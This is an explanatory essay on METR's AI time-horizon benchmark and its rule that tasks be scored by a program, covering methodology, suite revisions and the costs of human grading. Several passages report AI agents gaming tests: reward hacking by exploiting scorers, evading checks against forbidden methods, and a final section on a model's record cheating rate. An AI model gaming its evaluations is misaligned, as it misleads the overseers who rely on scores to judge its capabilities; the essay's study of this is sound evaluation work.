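# Automatic Scoring as an Entry Requirement for Tasks in AI Time-Horizon Suites

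## What a time horizon measures and how tasks get into the suite

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long those tasks take people. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands, open files and work through many steps. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The best-known horizons come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025), and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months over that period.

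A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long people take to do them, though people often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover everything a person might do in two hours, because METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to spread over several orders of magnitude.

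METR also requires that a program can check whether the agent succeeded at each task. It kept work that only a person can judge out of the suites behind the published figures at least until November 2026, when it became less clear whether this rule still held. Researchers and critics disagree about whether the rule distorts the horizon, and by how much. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how METR turns a collection of tasks into a figure in hours.

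### What a task consists of

Each task has written instructions, an environment with any starting files, and a scorer, which is a program that scores the result. The agent works in the environment until it finishes or reaches its limit on time or tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), and then the scorer runs.

The longer tasks come from two collections that METR built. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contains software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench contains seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. For very weak models, METR added Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), a set of single-step questions that take people between one and thirty seconds.

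Scorers vary a good deal across these collections. For short tasks, a program can compare the answer with a fixed key. In one three-second task, the agent picks the shell script out of four file names, and in a one-minute task, it looks up simple facts on Wikipedia. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, and has to infer the conversion rules from example files. A program can run the script and compare its output with the correct output.

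Other scorers measure a quantity. In one eight-hour task, the agent rewrites part of a tool for testing trading strategies to run on a graphics processor, aiming for a 30-fold speed-up without changing what the tool does. The obvious quantity to measure is running time. In one RE-Bench task, the agent has to repair a neural network with scrambled embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers). The score depends on the repaired model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.

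RE-Bench also has a task with a more subjective scorer. The agent trains GPT-2 to behave as a chatbot, and a second small language model judges whether the chatbot's replies are better than those of reference chatbots. The scoring is automatic because no person takes part, but the scorer has no answer key and doesn't measure speed. Automatic scoring therefore requires a program to make the decision, but the program doesn't have to follow a fixed rule.

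People are still involved at one point in METR's process, the check for reward hacking. An agent sometimes gets a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the work. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and several reviewers then check the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. The reviewers do not grade honest runs for quality, so a clumsy solution that satisfies the scorer still counts as a success.

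### How METR sets the length of a task

To place a task on the time axis, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. For the first suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

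A task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because some people take several times as long as others, and one very slow worker would otherwise dominate the estimate.

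In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with a co-author of the original paper, Filan objected to timing only people who can do the task. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving an easy differential equation may take about as long for somebody who knows how, though it is in a clear sense harder. Rein agreed and treated this as close to the purpose of the measure. He argued that benchmarks of expert questions already track how few people can do a task, and that models do very well on them but still struggle with errands. METR wants to exclude expertise and measure something closer to the number of steps a task requires, though Rein called this speculative.

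Time horizons also depend on whom METR times, and contractors new to a code base are slow. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. METR therefore describes its task lengths as the time a worker with little context, such as a new hire or freelancer, would need. Nobody has shown that the ratio from this small experiment holds everywhere, but if it did, a four-hour horizon would correspond to 13 to 48 minutes of a maintainer's time.

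The calculation leaves out failed attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. The successful times presumably understate the difficulty of a task that half the contractors could not finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking the failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The human times therefore leave considerable doubt about any single horizon and rather little about the pace of growth. One possible exception is that METR may have put stronger people on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

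### From a score to a pass

The horizon calculation needs a success or failure for each run. Some scorers produce that directly. For the others, METR applies a threshold meant to represent human performance, which it sets differently in its two main collections. In HCAST, each task has a target score that people try to reach, and the time they take becomes the task's length. The agent passes if it reaches the same score. In RE-Bench, the length is fixed at eight hours, and the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

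An HCAST threshold is a score that all the successful people reached. A RE-Bench threshold is an average, so if human scores spread evenly around it, about half of the human runs would fail by the same standard. Both thresholds discard information, because a run just under the threshold counts the same as one that achieved nothing, and an excellent solution counts no more than one that barely passes. When Kwa and colleagues reran part of their analysis with continuous scores, they still found o3 above the long-run trend.

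Agents try each task several times, because the same agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The original paper used about eight runs per task, and METR has since used six.

### The curve and a worked example

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For an agent with 50% horizon *h* and a task with baseline time *t*, the probability of success is

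*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The fit finds two numbers for each agent. The first, *h*, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, because the bracket is zero when *t* equals *h* and σ(0) is one half. The second, the slope β, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, β is the change in the log-odds of success per doubling of task length.

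An agent with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has about a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task. The task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the value inside σ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)). An eight-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, so the value is −0.6 and the probability is about 35%. A 16-hour task, which would fill two working days, is two doublings longer, so the value is −1.2 and the probability is about 23%.

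The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. For 80%, the value inside σ must be about 1.39, which at this slope is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore a little under 50 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a slope of 0.6 is realistic for this example.

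The success probabilities are averages over tasks of a given length, and success rates differ widely between individual tasks. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for an agent fairly well across the whole range of lengths, but much less well for any one task.

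The formula does not fit equally well across the range, because it assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose at close to the assumed rate elsewhere. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

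At the upper end, the suite has too few hard tasks. If an agent passes nearly every task, few failures are left for estimating where its curve crosses 50%, and small choices in the analysis begin to matter. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, the part of the fit that restrains extreme parameter values, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time.

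### The entry requirement, suite by suite

METR describes the tasks in its suites as self-contained and well-specified, with "clear success criteria that can be automatically evaluated". The other entry conditions help measure task length. A newcomer has to be able to do the task from the instructions alone, or the human completion times mean little. The task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

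Automatic scoring was a requirement from the beginning. Kwa and colleagues state that "All tasks are automatically scored with a continuous score or binary threshold". They also concede, in a passage quoted in Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph*, that the rule constrains the format of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended, with less need for "sensible value judgments".

METR has released three versions of its suite. TH1 accompanied the original paper in March 2025, TH1.1 replaced it in January 2026, and TH2 followed in November 2026.

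| Suite | Tasks | Tasks of 8 hours or more | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 (March 2025) | 170: 97 from HCAST, 7 from RE-Bench, 66 from SWAA | 14 | A program scores every task |
| TH1.1 (January 2026) | 228, after 73 additions from HCAST and 15 removals | 31 | Success criteria that a program can evaluate |
| TH2 (November 2026) | Newsroom America gives no count | Newsroom America mentions much longer tasks but no number | METR researchers score at least one task in the update; its role in the horizon is unclear |

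For TH1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had missed the first suite and had since passed its quality checks. It also revised 53 existing tasks and removed others. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had errors in their scoring functions. Some scorers had bugs for as long as the tasks were in use. Human times proved harder to check than scorers. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the rest had estimated lengths.

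When METR updated its task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of such shifts to the new task mix and random variation between runs, and only a small part to its new testing software. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Most of the new horizons lay within the old margins of error, which were wide. Still, METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". A horizon depends on the selection of tasks as well as the model, so a rule that excludes a whole class of tasks could plausibly matter at least as much as this modest change within HCAST.

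It is uncertain whether the rule applies to TH2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results on capabilities that bear on the speed of AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs, so the task could not have entered TH1.

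Newsroom America's account doesn't make clear whether METR includes the researchers' scores in the horizon or reports them separately. If it includes them, METR has relaxed its automatic-scoring requirement, and a TH2 horizon covers a wider kind of work than a TH1.1 horizon does. If it reports them separately, the horizon still measures work that a program can score, and the new tasks test how far it carries over to other work. Anyone comparing the November figures with earlier ones needs to know which METR chose.

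### Who can check the work, and when

METR requires tasks to be scorable, meaning that the evaluator can score the finished result automatically. It does not require them to be self-checkable, meaning that the agent can easily test its own progress while it works. Discussions of the requirement often confuse the two properties.

The Wikipedia task can be scored, but the agent can barely check its own work because only the evaluator has the answer key. The agent can read a second article, but it has no test to run. An HCAST task that Rein described to Filan is at the other extreme. The agent has to find a collision in a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm, meaning two different inputs that produce the same output. Finding a collision requires knowledge of the published attacks and some skill in adapting them, but the agent can check a candidate pair as easily as the scorer can,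 by running the algorithm twice.

Most tasks fall somewhere between. An agent writing the data-conversion script can test it on the example files, though the scorer may use others. In the trading-tool task, the agent can time its code after every change and see exactly how far it is from a 30-fold speed-up. It is harder for the agent to confirm that the faster tool still does everything the old one did, and a scorer with its own tests may catch a fault that the agent could not have noticed.

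The word "verifiable" blurs the difference between scoring a finished attempt and checking work during it. Newsroom America uses it for tasks whose success can be checked automatically, and links it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results and has driven gains in coding and mathematics. This training requires a developer to score thousands of finished attempts, but doesn't require the model to check its own work partway through. A task may therefore have a high pass rate because automatic scoring makes it suitable for training or, separately, because an agent can check its own work during the attempt.

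Kwa and colleagues noticed the second property in their own suite. They read the records of 63 failed runs, 31 by a GPT-4 model and 32 by OpenAI's o1, and the agents seemed to struggle when there were no clear feedback loops or when they had to look for relevant information. Every task in the suite had an automatic scorer, but a score at the end did not give the agents feedback while they worked. The observation rests on the researchers' impression of two models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Their tally of failures has categories for poor planning, faulty reasoning, giving up early and repeating failed actions, but none for missing feedback, so it doesn't show how often missing feedback caused a failure.

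## The kinds of work that automatic scoring keeps out

Automatic scoring is only one of five differences that Kwa and colleagues list between the tasks in TH1 and real work. The tasks also involve no other autonomous agents, seldom require the agent to conserve a limited resource, seldom penalize a single mistake, and take place in environments that barely change unless the agent changes them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, blames this tidiness on the use of tests that can be "mechanically judged as success or failure", which he thinks biases benchmarks toward "cut and dry tasks". Automatic scoring explains some of the differences, but METR could have removed others and still scored every task with a program.

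### Which differences come from the scorer

A program can easily enforce limits on resources, because it can count money, time or computation. In one RE-Bench task, for example, the agent has to predict the best settings for a large training run, but may experiment only with runs that use less than a fiftieth as much computation.

A program can also score tasks in which one mistake can mean failure, such as winning a game of chess. Kwa and colleagues say they avoided such tasks partly to save money on measuring how long humans take. Failed attempts cost money without producing a usable time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a full eight-hour attempt costs at least $400. If half the attempts succeed, one usable time costs about $800. If only one in ten succeeds, it costs up to $4,000, though less if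 people fail early.

The paper gives no reason for the static environments. A program could change prices during a trading task or crash a server on a schedule, and then score the result as usual. A more likely obstacle than scoring is the work of building such an environment and making it behave the same way for every person and agent.

Automatic scoring only partly explains the absence of other agents. A program can play the opponent in a game, and TH1 already includes five tasks in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary. People are harder to include because somebody would have to be available for every run, and METR makes about a thousand runs for each model it evaluates. A program also can't score a task if success means satisfying that person.

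Some of the tidiness of METR's tasks comes from choices outside the list of five. METR designs its tasks for newcomers, and it favors text because AI systems handle text better than images. Neither choice depends on how METR scores the work, so its tasks would still be tidier than most jobs if it dropped automatic scoring and changed nothing else.

### Work with no agreed right answer

The quality of judgment-heavy work depends on choices that experts must assess and may dispute. A scorer can only apply a standard that somebody wrote into it, so the task's author has to settle any dispute before the agent starts. If good reviewers would disagree, the scorer will reject some work that half of them would accept.

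Automatic scoring often admits a task but leaves out the judgment that the task involves. Kwa and colleagues describe a maintainer who fixes a bug and has to choose between a quick patch and a more thorough repair, depending on the organization's priorities. Both repairs will pass a test that checks whether the bug still occurs, so the choice between them doesn't affect the score.

In other cases, the filter removes whole tasks. SWE-bench Verified, which METR used to cross-check its trend, consists of real coding issues from open-source projects such as Django. Its makers kept only well-specified issues that a program could check. METR skipped that filter when it tested agents on five issues from one of its own code repositories. The maintainers graded every solution by hand, as they would review a colleague's code. They gave 0 to a solution that needed fundamental rework, 0.25 to one that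 needed small changes before merging, 0.75 to one with only minor blemishes, and 1 to one they could merge as it stood. On one issue, a maintainer scored 1 in 20 minutes, while a contractor scored 0.25 in 113 minutes. Scoring that issue with a program would have required somebody to write down beforehand everything the maintainers looked for.

Automatic scoring keeps out work whose success can only be judged much later. Newsroom America mentions choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Even if everyone agreed three years later that the direction was good, that would be too late for the scorer, which has to run when the agent finishes.

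A program can score some kinds of judgment. In one task METR reported in November 2026, models scored philosophical arguments. Once qualified people have scored the same arguments, a program can compare the two sets of scores. This works because the agent's whole output is a verdict in a fixed form, so it wouldn't work if the agent had to write the arguments.

### Work whose goal the worker sets

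In open-ended work, the worker decides part of the goal, and the result can take many forms. An automatic scorer has to be written for a specific kind of output, such as a file in a given format or a function with a given name. If the instruction is to make a tool better, one competent engineer might speed it up and another might delete half its features. A program that measures speed would fail the second version, even though users might prefer it.

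The issue on which the contractor earned 0.25 was of this sort. The description Kwa and colleagues print is a heading and one sentence, which says that part of METR's statistical code "does not reweight runs". It doesn't specify how the code should reweight them or what the output should then look like. A maintainer would know this or know whom to ask.

The paper also calls the RE-Bench tasks open-ended, but the agent chooses only the method. In one task, the agent has to make a training script run as fast as possible without changing the script's behavior. It can try any approach, and the scorer times the result. Automatic scoring allows a lot of this freedom, as long as the task's author has fixed the goal.

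Lee points out that in real workplaces people may not know which task needs doing, and that goals can change during a project. A scorer written beforehand tests for the original goal, so an agent fails if it discovers halfway through that this goal was a mistake and does something more sensible.

### Work that depends on other people

In collaborative work, success depends on how other people respond. An engineer may have to persuade a maintainer to accept a change, or find out what a client really wants. METR names two obstacles on its results page: most jobs require interaction with other people and involve measures of success that no algorithm can score.

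These obstacles don't always occur together. If an agent interviews a client to learn the requirements and then builds a data-conversion tool, a program can still test the tool, so the client adds expense but doesn't prevent automatic scoring. If the agent instead has to win the client's approval for a plan, the result is the client's answer. Another client might have answered differently, so two equally good agents could get different scores.

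A language model could play the client. The rule would presumably allow this, since METR admitted a task in which a model judges chatbots. But the agent would then have to persuade that model, and its score would indicate how well it persuades real clients only to the extent that the model responds as they would.

### Rewriting a task until a program can score it

Suppose METR had wanted TH1 to include the evaluation-design task from its November 2026 update, and had started from the instruction "Design an evaluation that our researchers would find useful."

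The task author could first specify the subject, for example by asking the agent to "design an evaluation of how well agents debug machine-learning code." All submissions would then address the same question, which would make them easier to compare. But the agent would no longer have to work out what is worth measuring, which requires knowing what the researchers have already measured and which of their decisions depend on the result.

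A program still can't judge a written proposal, so the task's author specifies what to submit: "Submit 20 debugging tasks, each with instructions, starting files, a sample solution and a scorer." A program can check that each task runs, that the sample solution passes and that an empty answer fails. But the agent can no longer propose a single week-long task or a study of engineers at work, even if either would be more informative. It also can't conclude that debugging needs human review, because every submitted task must have a scorer.

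Twenty trivial tasks would pass these checks, so the author needs a measurable substitute for "useful". One option is to run six existing models on the submission and require their scores to rank them in nearly the same order as an established coding benchmark does. Trivial tasks would then fail, because every model would solve them all. But this requirement would also admit a close imitation of the benchmark and reject an evaluation that revealed a mistake in the established ranking, even though researchers might find that evaluation the most useful of all.

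The author could forbid imitation, but a program detects copied text much more easily than copied ideas. METR met a similar limit in RE-Bench, where one task requires the agent to build a language model without certain programming methods. Agents sometimes use those methods indirectly, in ways that an automatic check can't catch. Kwa and colleagues judge that this cheating doesn't meaningfully affect their results.

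After these changes, the instruction reads "Write 20 original debugging tasks on which these six models finish in roughly the expected order." This is a reasonable engineering task, and stronger agents would probably do better at it. But scores on it are weak evidence about the original ability, because someone could pass with little idea of what researchers need or fail despite understanding it very well.

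The RE-Bench chatbot task shows a similar substitution in a real suite. The agent is told to turn GPT-2 into "an effective chatbot", but the score depends only on how often the judging model prefers the result, whether or not people would find it effective.

### Why longer tasks are harder to score

Kwa and colleagues concede that "realistic tasks rarely have automatic scoring", and scoring tasks automatically probably gets harder as they get longer. Lee argues that unclear goals, other people and disputes about quality will matter more once AI models take on work that lasts weeks or months. He adds that such work is hard to evaluate partly because people struggle to judge human workers in the same situations.

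A short task is usually a step in a plan that somebody else has made. In one type of SWAA question, the model completes a single word of code, and the surrounding code leaves little doubt about which word is right. A week-long task leaves many choices to the worker, and each can lead to good work that the scorer would misjudge. Suppose the scorer can judge 95% of sensible choices correctly. With 10 independent choices, it can correctly judge about 60% of good solutions (0.95 to the power of 10), and with 40 choices, about 13%. These numbers are invented and real choices aren't independent, but as long as each choice adds some risk, the scorer will misjudge a larger share of good solutions on longer tasks.

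The task's author can avoid the problem by specifying every choice in the instructions, but then the agent no longer makes those choices. To leave them to the agent in a long task, METR would usually need people to grade the result.

Long tasks are also scarce because they are expensive to time. Lee calculated that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to do it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR mostly cut off human attempts at eight hours and never obtained a successful timed attempt at the contributor's own task. METR's estimate for that task relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. Kwa replied that METR had already spent over $150,000 on timing people,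 and that building good tasks from scratch was very expensive.

METR admitted most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 with estimated lengths instead of measured human times, but it made no such exception for tasks without a scorer. The shortage of long tasks is therefore probably due more to the need for a scorer and the cost of building them than to the cost of timing people, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

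The shortage makes the highest horizon estimates sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, from about 14 and a half hours to 8 or 20 hours.

### Long tasks that a program can score

Long tasks can still be scored automatically. Lee describes one of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, which takes people about 30 hours. The agent repairs the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip. A program can measure the robot's speed and its distance from the path, so no one has to judge the result.

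Much larger software projects qualify too if somebody has already specified exactly what the software must do. A compiler, which translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run, can take a team years to write. A program can score it by using it to compile thousands of test programs and checking their output. The language's designers had to settle disputed choices before anyone could write those tests, so an agent that builds the compiler from their specification doesn't have to.

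## The case for admitting only tasks that a program can score

METR concedes that its tasks are tidier than most real work, but it has reasons for leaving out messier tasks. David Rein gave the simplest one when Filan asked him why METR concentrates on software. He said that a benchmark is much easier to run, and an agent's work much easier to evaluate, when a program can check the output. It is really hard, by contrast, to write code that decides whether a piece of fiction is any good.

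The restriction also limits METR less than it would limit someone measuring AI's effect on the whole economy. Rein said METR worries most about AI systems taking over much of the work of AI research, because progress could then become too fast for developers to check whether their newest systems are safe. METR therefore most wants to measure software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which contain a lot of scorable work. Rein acknowledged that developers concentrate on the same areas, so METR's results probably overstate what agents can do elsewhere.

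### One standard for every model and year

Rein said that before time horizons, researchers judged long-run progress by comparing an old benchmark with a newer, harder one and estimating the difference, and people with different expectations reached different conclusions. A time horizon puts GPT-2 and a 2026 model on a single scale, which only works if a pass means the same thing for both.

An automatic scorer applies the same standard until somebody edits it, which is hard to guarantee with human graders. Reviewers change jobs, and their expectations may rise as they see better work. If reviewers in 2026 rejected code that reviewers in 2023 would have accepted, newer models would look weaker than they are. The same people could grade old and new work together without knowing which model produced it, but METR would then have to pay to regrade the old work whenever it tested a new model.

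A fixed scoring standard helped METR in January 2026, when it replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check whether this affected its results, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. Across all the tasks, only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria, and METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the software around them. If people had graded the runs, METR would also have had to rule out a change in the graders.

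A fixed scorer doesn't make the whole series comparable, because some models become unavailable for retesting. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for TH1.1. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed different software to run, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new ones.

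### One target for people and agents

A time horizon compares an agent's success with the time people took to succeed, so success has to mean the same thing for both. In HCAST, the scorer applies the same target score to people and agents.

If reviewers scored the work instead of a program, the human completion time would be harder to define. The contractor whose work METR's maintainers scored at 0.25 hadn't completed the task after 113 minutes, and nobody knows how long an acceptable solution would have taken. METR could keep returning the work until a maintainer accepted it, but the time would then depend on how strict that maintainer was, and reviewers don't always agree.

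Automatic scoring also makes it simpler to pay people who attempt the tasks. METR typically pays a bonus for success, and Rein told Filan that this creates a perverse incentive, because some people abandon a hard task early to move on to tasks they can finish. If the bonus depended on a reviewer's opinion, people could also dispute the decision.

Rein's main worry about other measures of difficulty is that they are subjective. He said that people have very different ideas of which tasks are messy, and that one of his colleagues would call none of METR's tasks messy, partly because they all have algorithmic scorers. METR can report a horizon without settling that disagreement, because the horizon needs only a completion time and a pass-or-fail result.

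### What it would cost to have people grade every run

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, and METR runs each agent six times per task. That makes 1,368 runs per model, though METR gives the total as about 1,000. If an expert spent an hour reviewing each of the 1,368 runs, the review would take about 34 forty-hour weeks. At $50 an hour, the least that METR pays programmers according to Lee, it would cost about $68,000 per model. METR has not published its own estimate of the time or cost.

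Reviewing just two models would take more expert time than the 2,529 hours that METR's human attempts took for the whole first suite. METR can also reuse a human completion time for years, but it would have to repeat the review for every model. Reviewing all 14 models that it re-estimated for TH1.1 would have taken 19,152 hours, more than nine years of full-time work for one person.

Human review would probably cost more than the runs. Rein estimated in September 2025 that an agent's attempt at one of the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert to do it. An expert who earns $50 an hour costs $400 for an eight-hour task, so the agent's attempt would cost at most $40, while an hour of review at the same rate would cost $50.

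Human scoring would also delay the results. METR says that a model's runs should in theory take about a day, but that the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and people have to check suspicious runs. Ten reviewers working full time would need another three and a half weeks.

Money spent on review can't pay for more tasks, and METR badly needs more tasks to make its estimates more precise. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a researcher on the original study said they had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Using only 32 of the 170 tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide (the square root of 170/32). Long tasks matter most for strong models. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence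 interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

This calculation assumes an hour of expert review for every run, which exaggerates the time needed, because some tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, don't need an expert to check them. The 31 longest tasks produce 186 runs per model, which an expert could review in 558 hours at three hours each. Reviewing two runs of each long task instead of six would take 186 hours, or less than five weeks of full-time work. The time required is a strong argument against having people grade every run, but a much weaker one against having them grade a sample of long tasks.

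### What outsiders can rerun

METR publishes its analysis code and the raw data behind its horizons, and outsiders have used them to recalculate the horizons. ErnestScribbler changed the assumptions about human times, and Fithian used a different curve.

Public data also helped correct a critic's forecast. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* rebuilt METR's calculation and reproduced its main results. Leaving out every task with only an estimated human time made almost no difference. It then kept only the HCAST tasks that, as far as METR knew, nobody outside METR had seen. This seemed to move the date at which agents would reach a one-month horizon to 2039. METR's researchers replied that the filter had removed the easiest tasks, without which the horizons of models from before 2023 could not be estimated. The critic agreed and changed the date to mid-2030.

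If METR published human grades, outsiders could reanalyze them just as they can reanalyze automatic scores. An automatic scorer also lets them test new models without hiring reviewers. But METR keeps some tasks private so that developers don't train on them, and runs them only through providers that retain no data. RE-Bench is public, though METR compresses the solution files to keep them out of training data and asks people not to train on the tasks. Outsiders can therefore rerun only part of the suite, although they can recalculate every published horizon.

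### Why the trend may matter more than the level

Supporters of scorable tasks can accept that these tasks overstate what agents can do in real work and still defend METR's forecasts. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single model's horizon, because a suite with too many easy tasks raises every model's horizon together. In the discussion of *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, one of the researchers said they were most confident that the horizon on their tasks grows exponentially, then in the doubling time, then in the exact horizons, and least confident in how far any of this applies to real software work.

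Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their measurements are wrong by a factor of 10, the trend still predicts that in under a decade agents will be able to do a large share of week-long software tasks. If the measured horizon doubles every *d* months and the horizon on real work is always *k* times shorter, the real horizon will reach any given length *d* × log₂ *k* months after the measured one. For a factor of 10, that is a delay of about 3.3 doublings.

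How long that takes depends on the doubling time, which was about seven months in the original study. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that METR's November 2026 update gives about 3.6 months.

| Overstatement | Doublings | Delay if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Delay if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
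| 10 times | 3.3 | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 47 months | 24 months |

The faster time horizons grow, the less a given overstatement of them affects forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and found that the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If horizons double every seven months, correcting a tenfold overstatement would make both dates nearly two years later, a shift smaller than the three-year range they gave.

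The argument requires *k* to stay constant. Suppose the measured horizon is now 40 hours, about the working week that Faisal reports for recent models, and the real horizon is 4 hours. If both double every 3.6 months, the real horizon reaches a month of work in about 19 months. If the real horizon doubles half as fast, getting there takes about 39 months, and the measured horizon becomes a worse guide to the real one each month. METR's method does not guarantee that the two grow at the same pace, and only evidence about work outside the suite can show whether they do.

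A change in the task mix has already affected old and new models differently. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of GPT-4's November 2023 version on TH1's tasks and about 59 times on TH1.1's tasks, because GPT-5's estimate rose while the older model's fell. If the change had multiplied both horizons by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed at 16. Random variation between runs explains some of the difference, and both suites contain only scorable tasks, so this doesn't show how *k* behaves. It does show that a different selection of tasks can change the slope as well as the level.

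The level itself matters if a horizon serves as a warning threshold. Rein told Filan that METR would become much more concerned at a horizon of about 40 hours, because developers might then be able to delegate weeks of work to AI systems and speed up their research. If scorable tasks overstate 50% horizons tenfold, an agent that reaches this threshold would succeed, on average, on only about half of real four-hour tasks, and METR would become concerned a year or two too early. Rein also said that METR might be overestimating what models can do because it scores them algorithmically.

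For an organization that studies dangerous capabilities, a warning that comes too early may be better than one that comes too late. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* argues that the biases in METR's study consistently make its conclusions scarier, so readers could treat them as an upper bound. They are an upper bound only if scorers rarely reject good work.

### How far the scores can be trusted

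A program scores the same work the same way every time, but the score can be wrong. When METR prepared TH1.1, it removed 15 of TH1's 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, almost a third of the suite in total. Scoring errors were only one of the reasons, and METR doesn't say how many tasks each reason affected, so outsiders can't tell how many scorers were faulty. By then, METR had been publishing horizons based on these tasks for about ten months.

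An agent can also pass a task by cheating, and how METR treats those runs can affect the time horizon more than anything else in the calculation. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The same runs produced three very different horizons.

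| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

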